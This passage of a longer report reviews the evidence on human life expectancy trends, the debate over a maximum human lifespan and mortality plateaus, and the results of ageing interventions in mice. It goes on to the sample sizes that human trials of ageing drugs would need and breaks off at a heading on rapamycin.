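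*Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* (Steel, Bauer-Staeb and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 European countries and the four UK nations. The average yearly gain in life expectancy fell from 0.23 years in 1990–2011 to 0.15 in 2011–19, mainly because deaths from heart and circulatory disease fell more slowly. Medicine can already prevent many of these deaths. England's yearly gain dropped from 0.25 to 0.07 years, while Norway's rose slightly from 0.21 to 0.23. A biological limit would have slowed gains in Norway too, since people there already lived long lives. Body weight is a more likely cause, since it rose in every country studied.

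Andrade and Bonnet find the slowdown at different ages because they compare different periods. Andrade's baseline is people born early in the twentieth century, when preventing child deaths still added years to life expectancy. Bonnet's is the 1990s, when few child deaths were left to prevent. They agree about old age, where a treatment for ageing would have most of its effect. In the European regions, the chance of dying between 75 and 84 fell by about 1.4% a year in the 2010s, much as it had in the 1990s. If death rates fell that fast at every age, the worked example's life expectancy would rise by about 0.14 years per year.

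Neither study has much data on the very oldest, because Bonnet's age groups stop at 84 and Andrade treats everyone over 85 as a single group. The dispute about a maximum age begins with death rates among centenarians. *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* reports that in many countries these rates hardly fell in the preceding decade, even as death rates among younger people kept falling.

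### A ceiling near 115?

In 2016 Xiao Dong, Brandon Milholland and Jan Vijg claimed in *Nature* to have found evidence of a limit to human lifespan. They found that the highest age at death recorded each year rose until the mid-1990s and then hovered around 115. They put the chance of anyone dying at over 125 in a given year at less than 1 in 10,000.

Critics challenged the statistics. Newman and Easteal (2017), in *The dynamic upper limit of human lifespan*, attributed the result to uneven sample sizes, rounded ages and a mistake in handling logarithms, and found a limit that had been rising over time. Rootzén and Zholud (2017), in *Human life is unlimited*, objected that the series mixed data from different periods, and that a yearly record depends heavily on how many very old people die that year. When more of them die, the record tends to be higher, even if the odds of surviving each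 additional year are unchanged.

Milholland, Dong and Vijg (2018), in *The shortness of human life constitutes its limit*, replied by analysing countries separately. In France the yearly record rose and then began to fall, and in England and Wales its rise slowed by more than two thirds. But in the United States, which supplies more records than any other country, it kept rising. Japan's data began too late to show a change. A slowdown or fall in two of four countries is weak support for a limit that is supposed to apply to the whole species.

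In their reply, they also described a milder claim than most readers had understood. They wrote that they had meant an "effective limit", an age that in practice nobody will pass because the odds are so low, not an age at which death is certain. That brings them much closer to the statisticians who say there is no limit.

### Whether the risk of death stops rising

In *The Plateau of Human Mortality*, Barbi, Lagona and colleagues (2018) examined 3,836 Italians who were over 105 at some point between 2009 and 2015. They found that the risk of death was essentially the same at every age beyond 105. Under the Gompertz law, death rates would instead keep doubling until surviving even a few more months became very unlikely.

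Rootzén and Zholud reached a similar result for people over 110 (supercentenarians), using 566 carefully checked cases from Europe, North America, Japan and Australia. The data fitted a constant risk of death from age 110 on, with an average of 1.34 years left at any age. The chance of surviving another year was 47%, so the yearly chance of dying was about 53%. Their abstract gives 47% as the chance of dying, but the body of the paper shows that this is a mistake, as Milholland and colleagues noticed. Rootzén and Zholud detected no difference in risk between men and women, between regions, or between earlier and later deaths.

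If the risk of death stays constant after 110, no age is strictly impossible, hence the paper's title, but few people live much longer. The chance of living t more years is e^(−t/1.34), where 1.34 is the average number of years remaining, so the chance of living ten more years is about 1 in 1,700. The uncertainty in that average puts the chance between 1 in 900 and 1 in 3,600. The Gompertz curve in the worked example happens to give almost the same risk at 110, so comparing the two shows what difference the levelling-off makes after that age.

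| Chance that a 110-year-old reaches | If the risk stays constant | If it keeps rising as in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 47% | 46% |
| 115 | 1 in 42 | 1 in 120 |
| 120 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 330,000 |
| 125 | 1 in 73,000 | 1 in 150 billion |
| 130 | 1 in 3 million | practically nil |

Only about 2 women in 100,000 and 2 men in a million reach 110. Even if the risk of death stays constant after that age, a woman's chance of living to 120 is about 1 in 87 million. Milholland and colleagues compare calling lifespan "unlimited" in this sense to calling roulette winnings unlimited because a gambler can always bet on black again.

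### Why studies of the same question disagree

The usual explanation for a levelling-off in death rates is selection. Frail people die first, so those who reach 105 or 110 are unusually robust. Each person's risk of dying may keep rising even though the average risk among survivors does not.

Patricio and Missov (2026), in *Rescheduled, not redefined*, fitted a model of this kind to twelve populations with low death rates, for people born between 1840 and 1910. The model allowed for the possibility that people did not differ in frailty, in which case there would be no plateau, but the data raised the odds of a plateau in every cohort. The age at which the plateau began rose by about a quarter of a year with each birth year, and was above 108 for the latest-born cohorts.

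This could explain part of the disagreement. A study of French cohorts that starts at age 105 may include people whose risk of death is still rising, though more slowly, and will then find no plateau, while a study of earlier cohorts at the same ages will find one. It does not explain all of the disagreement, because researchers using the same Italian data have also reached different conclusions.

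The plateau is least certain for the youngest cohorts, which matter most for forecasts. Above age 108, most populations have fewer than ten deaths for each age and birth year, and some members of these cohorts may still be alive. In several countries the estimated risk of death on the plateau has also risen, lowering the yearly chance of survival from about a half towards a third. At one third, the chance of living ten more years is about 1 in 59,000. Patricio and Missov warn that part of this rise may reflect sparse data.

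Other researchers also use extreme value theory, as Rootzén and Zholud do, but find a fixed limit. Robben and Kleinow (2026), in *Socio-demographic inequalities in the maximum human lifespan*, had records for everyone aged 90 or over in Belgium and the Netherlands from 1995 to 2022. They fitted a curve with two parameters, a scale σ and a shape ξ, to survival beyond 100. If ξ is negative, the curve reaches zero at age 100 − σ/ξ. For a Belgian-born widow in a care home, σ is 2.12 and ξ is −0.135, which gives a maximum age of 115.6 years.

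The typical limit across social groups was about 117.6 years, but it was 120.7 for a widow living alone at 100 and 123.3 for a woman who had never married and lived alone. Robben and Kleinow point out that living alone at 100 is partly a sign of good health. Since the limit varies by five years or more with a person's living arrangements, it seems to reflect how quickly different groups die more than a fixed biological maximum.

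Another reason to doubt the limit is that it is extrapolated from a curve shaped mostly by people between 100 and 106, whose risk of death is still rising in many populations. Fewer than 3% of the roughly 49,000 centenarians in the study were last recorded at over 106. *Human mortality at extreme age* raises much the same objection to an earlier Dutch study, in which 97% of the people had died by 101.

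Estimates of a maximum age also depend on how researchers gather the data. If a database covers only deaths up to 2003, someone who turned 110 in 2000 can appear in it only by dying before 114. Anyone who lived longer is missing, which makes long survival look rarer than it is. When Rootzén and Zholud ignored this effect, the Japanese data gave a limit of exactly 116. When they corrected for it, their analysis no longer gave a limit.

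Some models put the limit higher. *Limits to lifespan growth* derives a maximum of about 124 to 125 years from the survival curves of Swedish and Japanese women. *Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings*, a review, describes a model based on blood markers of ageing, in which the body can no longer sustain itself at some age between 120 and 150. That estimate is very uncertain, as its 30-year range shows, because the model has to project the markers far past the age of almost everyone whose blood has been sampled.

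### How high the record could go by 2100

More people reach 110 every decade, so the record age is likely to rise even if their risk of death never changes. Pearce and Raftery (2021), in *Probabilistic forecasting of maximum human lifespan by 2100 using Bayesian population projections*, combined the constant-risk model with forecasts of how many people in 13 countries will reach 110. They updated the model with 1,119 cases and got almost the same risk as Rootzén and Zholud.

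| Age | Chance that someone reaches it, 2020–2100 |
|---|---|
| 124 | 99.9% |
| 126 | 89% |
| 128 | 44% |
| 130 | 13% |
| 132 | 3% |
| 136 | 0.2% |

At these odds, roughly 300,000 people in those countries will reach 110 in the coming decades. The record would still rise slowly, because under a constant risk of death, ten times as many supercentenarians would add only about three years to the expected record. Even among a million supercentenarians, the chance that one would reach 150 is only about 1 in 5 million. The 25% chance that Metaculus users gave to someone born before 2001 reaching that age therefore depends almost entirely on new medicine rather than present trends.

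The forecast also depends on a constant risk of death up to 130, beyond any age on record. If the risk keeps rising slowly, reaching the high ages in the table becomes far less likely. However, McCarthy and Wang (2023), in *Mortality postponement and compression at older ages in human cohorts*, found that death is being postponed to an unprecedented extent among people born between about 1900 and 1950 in 19 countries. Most of them are still too young to break records. That would explain why no one has broken the age record since the 1990s, and it suggests that someone may do so without any new kind of treatment.

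### How far to trust the ages

A tiny number of wrong birth dates can badly distort statistics about the very old. In the worked example, about 1,700 of a million 90-year-olds reach 110. If officials wrongly recorded one in 10,000 of those 90-year-olds as 110, there would be 100 false cases. Ten years later, the genuine 110-year-olds would all be dead, but about 18 of the false cases would still be alive, aged 100 but recorded as 120.

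Newman (2018), in *Plane inclinations*, argued that rare, random errors of this kind could produce the Italian plateau even if the true risk of death kept rising. Wachter, who had worked on the Italian study, replied in *Hypothetical errors and plateaus* (2018) that the error rates would have to be implausibly high. For Italians over 110, researchers had collected the birth certificates, and the way Italy registered births rules out the clerical errors that Newman assumed. That is a good answer for this group, but it is small. For Italians aged 105 to 109, whether Wachter's answer holds depends on how common errors are.

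Checked databases are better but not perfect. The International Database on Longevity, which both Rootzén and Zholud and Pearce and Raftery used, includes only people whose ages researchers have verified. But it still listed Lucy Hannah, an American, as having died at 117 after amateur researchers had found that she was probably about 20 years younger. It has since lost its Swiss and Italian cases because of privacy rules.

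The most famous case is the record holder, Jeanne Calment of Arles, France, who died in 1997 at 122 years and 164 days, more than three years older than anyone else in the database. *Evidence That Jeanne Calment Died in 1934—Not 1997* (Zak, 2019) revived an old suggestion that the woman who died in 1997 was Calment's daughter Yvonne. On this theory, Jeanne died in 1934, and the family registered the death as Yvonne's to avoid paying inheritance tax again soon after Jeanne's father had died.

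Zak's evidence consists of several oddities. The old woman said that she had met Van Gogh in her father's shop, but Yvonne's father, not Jeanne's, owned a shop. She remembered a maid walking her to school, but the most likely maid was ten years younger than Jeanne. Zak also calculated that a group of 80 supercentenarians had only a 1.4% chance of including anyone so old. Rootzén and Zholud, using all 566 supercentenarians in their data, put the chance at 5%.

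None of this is decisive, and Zak admits that no single piece of evidence is. People over 110 can confuse their fathers with their husbands. The calculation starts from the world's most surprising case, which will look improbable in any data. The researchers who verified Calment's age knew of the theory and rejected it. Pearce and Raftery judge the evidence against Calment to be weak, and they got much the same forecast when they left her record out. The dispute affects whether the record is 122 or 119, but it hardly changes estimates of the risk of death after 110.

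### What a limit would mean for people who receive treatment

Every estimate of a maximum age comes from people whose ageing had not been treated, so it reflects current death rates, which gerotherapeutics are meant to lower. If a drug halved the death rate of people over 110, their chance of living ten more years would rise from 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 42, and the apparent limit would rise too. *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* gives a more extreme comparison. Half of people would die within a year if their risk of death stayed at that of a Swiss 110-year-old, but half would live at least another 1,992 years if it stayed at that of a 20-year-old.

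Milholland and colleagues, who argue for a limit on human lifespan, expect it to hold unless there are unprecedented breakthroughs, and they see no scientific reason why efforts to extend lifespan could not succeed. Blagosklonny (2021) goes further in the opinion piece *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, arguing that centenarians die quickly partly because doctors do not diagnose and treat them as thoroughly as younger patients. If so, giving them the same care could raise the record lifespan a little, but nobody has tested this in a trial.

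A limit would still make some forecasts less plausible. If it comes from damage that no drug can repair, curing heart disease and cancer would help more people reach 115 or 120 but not live beyond that. The average of 150 that Amodei suggests would be impossible unless treatment raised the limit by decades. The highest recorded age could also be used as a slow test of whether the limit is rising. Rootzén and Zholud expected the highest age recorded between 2018 and 2042 to fall between 119 and 128, and wrote that a record outside that range would suggest that survival had changed.

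A life expectancy of 100 does not require anyone to break the longevity record. In the worked example, cutting death rates by 79% at every age raises life expectancy to 100. If every survivor died on their 115th birthday, that average would fall by only about three months. If slower ageing had produced the average of 100, the same limit would lower it by about a year. A maximum age of 115 would therefore still allow an average of almost 100, provided that most people lived to at least 100.

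## How ageing works and what has slowed it in animals

Ordinary medicine has done little to lower death rates among people in their late nineties, so an average lifespan of 100 probably depends on slowing ageing itself. Nobody has done that in people, but researchers have used drugs to lengthen the lives of mice by 25% to 35%. In the worked example, where people live 84.2 years on average, a gain of 19% would bring the average to 100. Much therefore depends on why these drugs work in mice and how much of the effect would carry over to people.

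### Why animals age

Animals age mainly because natural selection has little influence on what happens to them late in life. If predators, cold and hunger kill half of a species' adults every year, only about one in 1,000 survives ten years. A mutation that causes heart failure at age ten then hardly reduces the number of offspring its carriers leave, so it can spread by chance. The biologist Peter Medawar proposed this explanation around 1950.

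In 1957 George Williams added that a gene that helps young animals to breed will spread even if it harms them in old age, because many more animals live long enough to benefit than to suffer. Thomas Kirkwood later applied similar reasoning to energy. Food an animal uses to repair its body can't go to growth or offspring, and a mouse that an owl will probably eat within a year gains little from a body that could last ten. Selection therefore favours only as much repair as an animal needs for the time it is likely to survive in the wild.

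This would also explain why lifespans differ so much between species. If wings, a shell or a burrow cut the yearly death rate from 50% to 10%, 35% of animals would survive ten years, and selection would remove many of the mutations that kill at that age. *Targeting multiple hallmarks of mammalian aging with combinations of interventions* gives the example of naked mole-rats, burrowing animals that are about the size of mice but live far longer and show almost no decline with age.

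Cataracts take about 70 years to form in a person, 20 in a horse, 10 in a dog and 2 in a mouse (Keshavarz, Xie and colleagues, 2022, *Targeting the “hallmarks of aging” to slow aging and treat age-related disease*). The same kind of damage can evidently build up at very different speeds. But evolution produced those differences over millions of years, and a drug would have to produce a similar difference within an adult's lifetime.

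### How much of human lifespan is inherited

Genes may explain more of the differences in human lifespan than researchers used to think. Studies of twins had put the heritability of lifespan, the share of the variation in a population that comes from genetic differences, at 20% to 25%. Recent studies of large family trees put it at 6% to 16%. Shenhar, Pridham and colleagues (2026), in *Heritability of intrinsic human life span is about 50%*, estimated it at about 55% after removing the effect of deaths from outside causes such as accidents and infections.

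Such deaths hide the influence of genes on lifespan. If one identical twin dies of typhoid at 30 and the other of heart disease at 80, their lifespans look unrelated, even if their bodies aged in the same way. In one of the team's simulations, the correlation between identical twins' lifespans was 0.37 when nobody died of outside causes, but 0.13 when such causes killed 0.3% of people a year.

The older Danish and Swedish twin studies did not record causes of death in enough detail to remove deaths from outside causes one by one. Shenhar and colleagues instead fitted two mathematical models to the death rates of the time, then set deaths from outside causes to zero. They tested this approach on Swedish twins born between 1900 and 1935. Over those birth years, deaths from outside causes fell to about a third of their earlier level and the uncorrected heritability roughly doubled, as the models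 predict. This supports the direction of the correction more than its exact size, which still depends on the models.

*Dynamics of genetic and somatic trade-offs in ageing and mortality* traces about 27% of the variation in lifespan among female mice, and 30% to 50% among males, to 29 regions of the genome.

A heritability of 55% does not limit how far the average can rise. Height is strongly inherited, yet people in many countries grew much taller in the twentieth century as their diets improved. The result is useful to drug developers because it suggests that some genes affect how long people live in ways a drug might copy.

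### What goes wrong in old cells

In 2013 the biologist Carlos López-Otín and colleagues sorted the changes that come with age into nine "hallmarks of ageing", and later extended the list to twelve.

| Hallmark | What happens with age |
|---|---|
| Genomic instability | Damage to DNA builds up faster than cells repair it |
| Telomere attrition | The caps on the ends of chromosomes shorten, until cells can no longer divide |
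| Epigenetic alterations | The chemical marks that control which genes a cell uses drift out of place |
| Loss of proteostasis | Misshapen proteins accumulate |
| Disabled macroautophagy | Cells recycle fewer of their worn-out parts |
| Deregulated nutrient sensing | Signals that food is plentiful stay too strong, so cells grow when they should repair themselves |
| Mitochondrial dysfunction | The structures that supply cells with energy work less well |
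| Cellular senescence | Damaged cells stop dividing but do not die, and release harmful substances |
| Stem cell exhaustion | The body makes fewer new cells to replace lost ones |
| Altered intercellular communication | Hormones and other signals between cells become unreliable |
| Chronic inflammation | The immune system stays mildly active without an infection |
| Dysbiosis | The mix of bacteria in the gut changes for the worse |

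The list describes old bodies well, but it is much harder to show that any item on it causes ageing. *In Vivo Chemical Reprogramming Is Associated With a Toxic Accumulation* notes that several leading theories of ageing lack causal evidence that treating the feature they emphasise reliably lengthens the lives of mammals.

Treating one hallmark can also make another problem worse. Friend points out in the New Yorker article *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025) that senescence helps to block tumours by stopping damaged cells from multiplying. A drug that left too few senescent cells could therefore be dangerous.

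### Long-lived worms and dwarf mice

In the 1990s, researchers found that a mutation in a single gene doubled the lifespan of the worm *C. elegans*, which normally lives about three weeks. The gene, *daf-2*, carries the instructions for a receptor for insulin-like hormones, which signal that food is plentiful. Friend reports that the biologists Gordon Lithgow and Simon Melov then predicted on a bar napkin that mammals' lifespans would at least double within five years. Melov now says that "the five- to ten-year horizon for huge breakthroughs has never gotten any closer".

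In 1996, researchers showed that such mutations can also extend life in mice. Other biologists had expected them to work only in worms, which can enter a dormant state when food runs short. Ames dwarf mice have a mutation that disrupts the pituitary gland, so they lack growth hormone, and they live more than 40% longer than normal mice. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller, 2026) reports that mutations blocking growth hormone or its effects typically add 20% to 40% to lifespan.

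Part of this benefit arises before adulthood. When Andrzej Bartke and colleagues gave young Ames mice growth hormone for only six weeks, the mice lost their extra lifespan. Treating adult humans might therefore not reproduce the benefit.

### Eating less, or taking rapamycin

Calorie restriction means feeding animals 30% to 60% less than they would choose to eat, without causing malnutrition. By 1935, researchers had shown that it makes rats live longer, and later studies found the same in both sexes and in many strains of mice and rats.

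One likely reason is an enzyme called mTOR, which is part of two larger assemblies, mTORC1 and mTORC2. When amino acids and hormones signal that food is plentiful, mTORC1 makes cells build proteins and grow, and slows the recycling of worn-out parts. When its activity falls, cells build less and recycle more. Rapamycin, which comes from a soil bacterium found on Easter Island, lowers mTORC1 activity without any change in diet. It does this by attaching to a small protein, and the pair then binds to mTORC1.

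Rapamycin and calorie restriction work in partly different ways, though. Lamming (2026), in *Bench to bedside*, reports that they cause very different molecular changes in mice and that their effects on lifespan partly add up in flies. In some tissues, mTORC1 is more active after a meal in mice on restricted diets than in mice that eat freely.

Rapamycin also has side effects. It suppresses the immune system, which is why doctors give it to transplant patients, and it can raise blood sugar and blood fats. High doses over a long period use up the free mTOR that cells need to make new mTORC2, and the resulting loss of mTORC2 causes much of the harm. Smaller or less frequent doses mostly spare mTORC2, but may also do less good.

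The most reliable lifespan experiments come from the Interventions Testing Program, which the US National Institute on Aging funds. Three laboratories run each experiment separately, using genetically varied mice of both sexes. They use enough mice for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in lifespan, and publish every result, including the failures. Austad and colleagues count 14 drugs or combinations that have lengthened life in at least one sex.

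Rapamycin had the largest effect of any single drug. It raised the median lifespan, the age by which half the animals have died, by 26% in females and 23% in males. Rapamycin combined with acarbose, a diabetes drug, raised it by 29% in males. Nine of the 14 treatments worked only in males, and nobody knows why. One of them, the diabetes drug canagliflozin, shortened the lives of females that started it at 16 months.

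The 26% and 23% gains come from mice that started a high dose of rapamycin at nine months. In Lamming's table of experiments, mice that started the same dose at 20 months gained about half as much, 15% if female and 11% if male. This suggests that starting in midlife brings less than the "essentially full" benefit Austad and colleagues describe. The timing matters for national averages because many of the first people to receive any new treatment would already be middle-aged or old.

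### Rapamycin with trametinib

The Ras pathway, a second growth signal, also affects lifespan. In *The geroprotectors trametinib and rapamycin combine additively to extend mouse healthspan* (2025), Gkioni, Nespital and colleagues combined rapamycin with trametinib, a melanoma drug that blocks this pathway. They treated mice from the age of six months, with about 100 females and 120 males in each group, and gave rapamycin only every other week.

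| Treatment | Gain in median lifespan, females | Gain in median lifespan, males |
|---|---|---|
| Trametinib | 7.2% | 10.2% |
| Rapamycin | 17.4% | 16.6% |
| Both | 34.9% | 27.4% |

The combination of rapamycin and trametinib also raised maximum lifespan, by 32% in female mice and 26% in males. Trametinib did not prevent the side effects seen in mice on rapamycin alone, which were high blood sugar and fatty livers.

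### Senescent cells and IL-11

Senescent cells survive because certain proteins protect them from the self-destruction that normally removes damaged cells. Drugs called senolytics block those proteins, so senescent cells die while most healthy cells live. Another approach is to block the signals that make cells senescent.

One such signal is IL-11, a protein that promotes inflammation and scarring. *Inhibition of IL-11 signalling extends mammalian healthspan and lifespan* (Widjaja, Lim and colleagues, 2024) found that mice make more of it in the liver, fat and muscle as they age. IL-11 acts through a chain of enzymes to activate mTORC1, the protein complex that rapamycin blocks. Human cells exposed to IL-11 in the laboratory showed signs of senescence, which rapamycin prevented.

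Widjaja and colleagues bred mice without the IL-11 gene. These mice had a median lifespan of 151 weeks, against 121 for normal mice. They also gave normal mice monthly injections of an antibody that blocks IL-11, starting at 75 weeks, an age they compare to about 55 years in a person. The treatment raised median lifespan from 117 to 146 weeks in females and from 130 to 160 weeks in males.

Blocking IL-11 from midlife lengthened mice's lives by almost a quarter, more than rapamycin does when started late. But this result comes from one team, whereas at least twelve groups outside the Interventions Testing Program have tested rapamycin's effect on mouse lifespan. Anti-IL-11 drugs are already in early human trials for lung scarring.

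### Partial reprogramming

Partial reprogramming is meant to restore a younger pattern of the chemical marks that control which genes a cell uses. Four proteins called Yamanaka factors can turn an adult cell back into a stem cell that can become almost any type of cell. In a living animal, cells that lose their identity this way can form tumours, and one of the four proteins, c-MYC, promotes cancer. Researchers therefore switch on the genes for these proteins only in short bursts and often leave out c-MYC. Some have used AI to redesign the proteins.

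The first lifespan experiment used mice with a genetic defect that makes them age abnormally fast. *Reprogramming* reports a median lifespan of 24 weeks with the treatment and 18 without it. These mice are a poor model of normal ageing, because the treatment may only have offset the defect.

Cano Macip, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Gene Therapy-Mediated Partial Reprogramming Extends Lifespan and Reverses Age-Related Changes*, used normal male mice aged 124 weeks, equivalent to about 77 human years. They injected the mice with two viruses, one carrying the genes for three of the factors and the other carrying a switch for those genes that the antibiotic doxycycline turns on. The mice then drank doxycycline every other week.

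Treated mice lived a median of another 18.5 weeks, compared with 8.9 for untreated mice. The researchers, most of whom work for the company Rejuvenate Bio, therefore reported a 109% gain in remaining life. Measured from birth, median lifespan rose 7%, from 133 weeks to 142.5. Both figures are correct, but only the second can be compared with rapamycin's 26%. In the worked example, a 7% gain would raise life expectancy from 84 to 90.

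Other results are mixed. *Cognitive rejuvenation in old rats by hippocampal OSKM gene therapy* describes a study in which reprogramming in middle age improved mice's memory but did not lengthen their lives. *Partial Reprogramming Is Conserved from Insect to Mammal* reports that bursts of the factors lengthened fruit flies' lives, and that adding a senolytic made their deaths cluster in a narrower range of ages. Replacing the genes with chemicals would be simpler, but in mice the chemicals caused a toxic build-up of fat droplets.

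### Amodei's figure for rodents

Amodei wrote in a 2024 essay that existing drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%. Researchers use mice in most of these experiments, and in mice only the best combination of drugs adds about 25%. In an experiment published after his essay, rapamycin and trametinib together lengthened maximum lifespan by 26% to 32%, and rapamycin alone lengthened it by 17% to 18%.

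The upper figure applies more to gene changes than to drugs. According to *Targeting multiple hallmarks of mammalian aging with combinations of interventions*, no single intervention has extended mouse lifespan by more than 50%, and the largest gains come from dwarf mutations. The doubling of human lifespan that Amodei describes would therefore require a much larger effect in people than any drug has had in mice.

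### Slower ageing or fewer cancers

Cancer kills 70% to 90% of laboratory mice that die naturally in old age, so a drug that only prevented tumours would make mice live longer without slowing ageing. Keshavarz and colleagues reviewed the mouse experiments that the original hallmarks paper cited as evidence, and found that more than 80% of the treatments and gene changes that lengthened life were already known to act against cancer. They often did so in young animals or in cells in a dish, where slower ageing cannot be the explanation.

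Researchers can test for broader effects by examining many organs in old animals. The next table lists the best evidence of this kind and the main reasons for doubt.

| Treatment in mice | Evidence of broadly slower ageing | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Calorie restriction | Delays dozens of changes, including loss of muscle, heart and kidney function | Impairs the immune system in some studies |
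| Growth hormone mutations | Many age-related diseases start later | Part of the effect arises before adulthood |
| Rapamycin | Fewer changes in the liver, heart, tendons, adrenal glands and womb lining at 22 months | Also acts against cancer |
| Rapamycin with trametinib | Less inflammation in the brain and kidneys | Fewer liver tumours, and no gain in endurance or coordination |
| IL-11 antibody | Stronger muscles, and no increase in frailty over 25 weeks | Tumours in 3 of 19 treated mice, against 22 of 36 untreated |
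| Reprogramming gene therapy | Lower frailty scores, and younger DNA marks in the liver and heart | One experiment, in males only |

Calorie restriction has the strongest evidence for broadly slowing ageing, followed by rapamycin. The IL-11 antibody may also slow ageing, but it reduces tumours enough to explain much of its effect on lifespan.

A treatment can make an old organ healthier without slowing ageing. If a drug makes mice stronger at 3 months old as well as at 20 months, it may simply make mice stronger at any age. *Deep phenotyping and lifetime trajectories reveal limited effects of longevity regulators* compared young and old animals for this reason and found only limited effects on ageing. In the IL-11 experiments, mice without the gene already had stronger muscles when young. *Every-other-day feeding extends lifespan but fails to delay many symptoms of aging* reached a similar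 conclusion about a diet related to calorie restriction.

A stricter test is whether the rate of ageing falls, meaning that death rates rise more slowly with age (the Gompertz measure). *A Reassessment of Genes Modulating Aging in Mice* (de Magalhães, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) applied this test to 30 gene changes that lengthen life. Only two lowered the rate of ageing, while eleven raised it. Most of the changes lengthened life by lowering death rates in early adulthood, as medicine has done in people. The same team had found earlier that calorie restriction does lower the rate of ageing.

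The test is rough, because many of the experiments had fewer than 50 mice per group. For one of the two genes, *Cisd2*, both raising and lowering its activity seemed to slow ageing in females, which is more likely to be chance than a real effect.

A treatment can also stretch every stage of life, including the last and sickest. *Life-extending interventions do not necessarily result in compression of morbidity* explains that if the pattern of survival stays the same over a longer life, the period of illness should lengthen in proportion. If life became 25% longer in this way, the average person's roughly ten years of poor health would become about 13.

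### Why the gains may shrink in people

A rough calculation shows that the difference in causes of death has a large effect. A drug that halved cancer deaths at every age and did nothing else would cut total death rates by 40% if cancer caused 80% of deaths, as it does in the Interventions Testing Program's mice. Death rates double about every 110 days in a typical control group from de Magalhães and colleagues' data, so the mice would live about 80 days longer, a gain of 10%. With Sacher's doubling time of 220 days, the gain would be 20%.

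In people, cancer causes about 22% of deaths, so the same drug would cut total death rates by 11% and add 1.2 years, or 1.4%. A drug that only treats cancer could therefore look like a major longevity drug in mice but barely change human life expectancy. Friend also notes that mice do not have heart attacks or get Alzheimer's disease, and that more than 80% of treatments tested in animals fail in people.

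Treatments also look better than they are when the untreated mice used for comparison die young. *On standardization of controls in lifespan studies* compares untreated males of one common strain, C57BL/6J, and finds that their median lifespan ranged from 800 to 970 days across several studies. That is a difference of 21%, whereas successful treatments typically add no more than 15%. In most of the well-known experiments the paper examined, the treated mice did not outlive the longest-lived untreated mice from other studies. Rapamycin was a notable exception.

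Rapamycin studies can have this problem too. The largest gain in Lamming's table, 43% in males, came from an experiment in which the untreated males lived only 509 days. The treated males therefore lived about 730 days, less than untreated males of closely related strains in other laboratories.

Gains also seem smaller in longer-lived species. A single mutation can at least double the lifespan of worms, while a combination of three drugs added 48% in flies and the best combination of drugs added 35% in mice. This may partly be because researchers have tried more interventions in short-lived animals, since they can test thousands of mutations in worms for the cost of a few mouse experiments. But evolutionary theory also gives a reason to expect smaller gains, because long-lived animals have already evolved better repair, so a drug that boosts repair in a mouse may add little in a person.

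Two American trials of calorie restriction in rhesus monkeys, which began in 1987 and 1989, gave conflicting results. At the Wisconsin National Primate Research Center, the control monkeys ate as much as they liked, and the monkeys on restricted diets outlived them. At the National Institute on Aging, the controls ate fixed portions and weighed less, and further restriction did not lengthen life. Calorie restriction may therefore mostly prevent the harm from overeating, although the trials also differed in other ways, including the ages at which monkeys started. That would make it less useful to people who are already lean. Laboratory mice usually eat as much as they like, so experiments on them may overstate the benefits of restriction.

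Dogs should provide a better test of rapamycin than most laboratory mice because they share people's homes and vary widely in their genes and surroundings. The Test of Rapamycin in Aging Dogs is giving healthy, middle-aged large dogs a weekly dose or a placebo for three years. It had enrolled 158 dogs by 2025 and has no results yet. With so few animals, the trial could probably detect only a large effect on lifespan.

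The first result in primates comes from an experiment with 66 middle-aged marmosets, which are small South American monkeys. Those on rapamycin lived 15% longer than the controls, according to preliminary figures that Lamming cites. This gain is smaller than rapamycin's best results in mice, but it is the best evidence so far that the drug can lengthen life in an animal closely related to people. The same gain would raise life expectancy in the worked example to about 97.

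## What has been tested in people

No trial has shown that any treatment lengthens human life by slowing ageing. As of 2025, the longest placebo-controlled trial of rapamycin for healthy ageing had run for 48 weeks, and the main trial planned for metformin, a diabetes drug, was still a proposal. The first treatment based on partial reprogramming has been given to only a few patients, by injection into the eye. Some ordinary drugs lower deaths from all causes among people with particular conditions, but it is debatable whether they slow ageing. Evidence is lacking partly because a trial that could settle the question would have to be very large.

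### How many people a trial needs

A trial can separate a drug's effect from luck only once enough people in it have died. If half the participants take the drug and half a placebo, the usual formula is

deaths needed = 31.4 / (ln r)²

where r is the death rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the placebo group. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm. A drug that cuts deaths by 10% (r = 0.9) requires about 2,830 deaths, and one that cuts them by 25% requires about 380.

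In the worked example, a 65-year-old has only a 0.8% chance of dying within a year, so a trial's length strongly affects how many 65-year-olds it must recruit.

| Length of trial | Share of placebo group who die | People needed to detect a 10% fall in deaths | People needed to detect a 25% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.8% | 105,000 | 15,000 |
| 5 years | 5.2% | 57,000 | 8,300 |
| 10 years | 13% | 23,000 | 3,300 |
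| 20 years | 41% | 7,200 | 1,000 |

A 10% fall in death rates at every age adds about one year to life expectancy, and a 25% fall adds almost three. Proving that a drug adds one year would therefore take a trial of 57,000 people lasting five years. Americans die at higher rates than the people in the example, so a US trial could be somewhat smaller. But volunteers are usually healthier than average and some stop taking their pills, which would increase the number of people needed.

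Very strong drugs are much easier to test. If a treatment immediately cut death rates by 79%, enough to raise life expectancy to 100, a trial following about 500 people for five years would probably detect the effect. This supports Amodei's point that trials are slow largely because drugs are weak.

A drug that only slows ageing from the day people start taking it would need a very large trial. Suppose 65-year-olds take a drug that makes their death rates rise 27% more slowly with age, a slowdown that would raise the average lifespan to 100 if it began at 30. In the first five years they would have only 7% fewer deaths than the placebo group, because both groups start in the same condition. Detecting the drug's effect would take about 120,000 people over five years, or 11,000 over ten. A treatment that repaired existing damage would show its effect sooner.

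### Eating less

CALERIE, an American trial, is the main test of long-term calorie restriction in people who are not obese. Researchers asked 143 adults to eat 25% fewer calories for two years, while 75 others ate as usual. All were between 21 and 50 when they joined. The calorie-restriction group cut their intake by about 12% on average, lost about a tenth of their weight, and had better blood pressure, cholesterol and insulin sensitivity than the others.

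People that young rarely die, so the trial could not measure any effect on survival. The volunteers were motivated and had professional support but managed only half of the planned calorie cut, so calorie restriction is unlikely to change national life expectancy much, even if it extends life.

### Rapamycin

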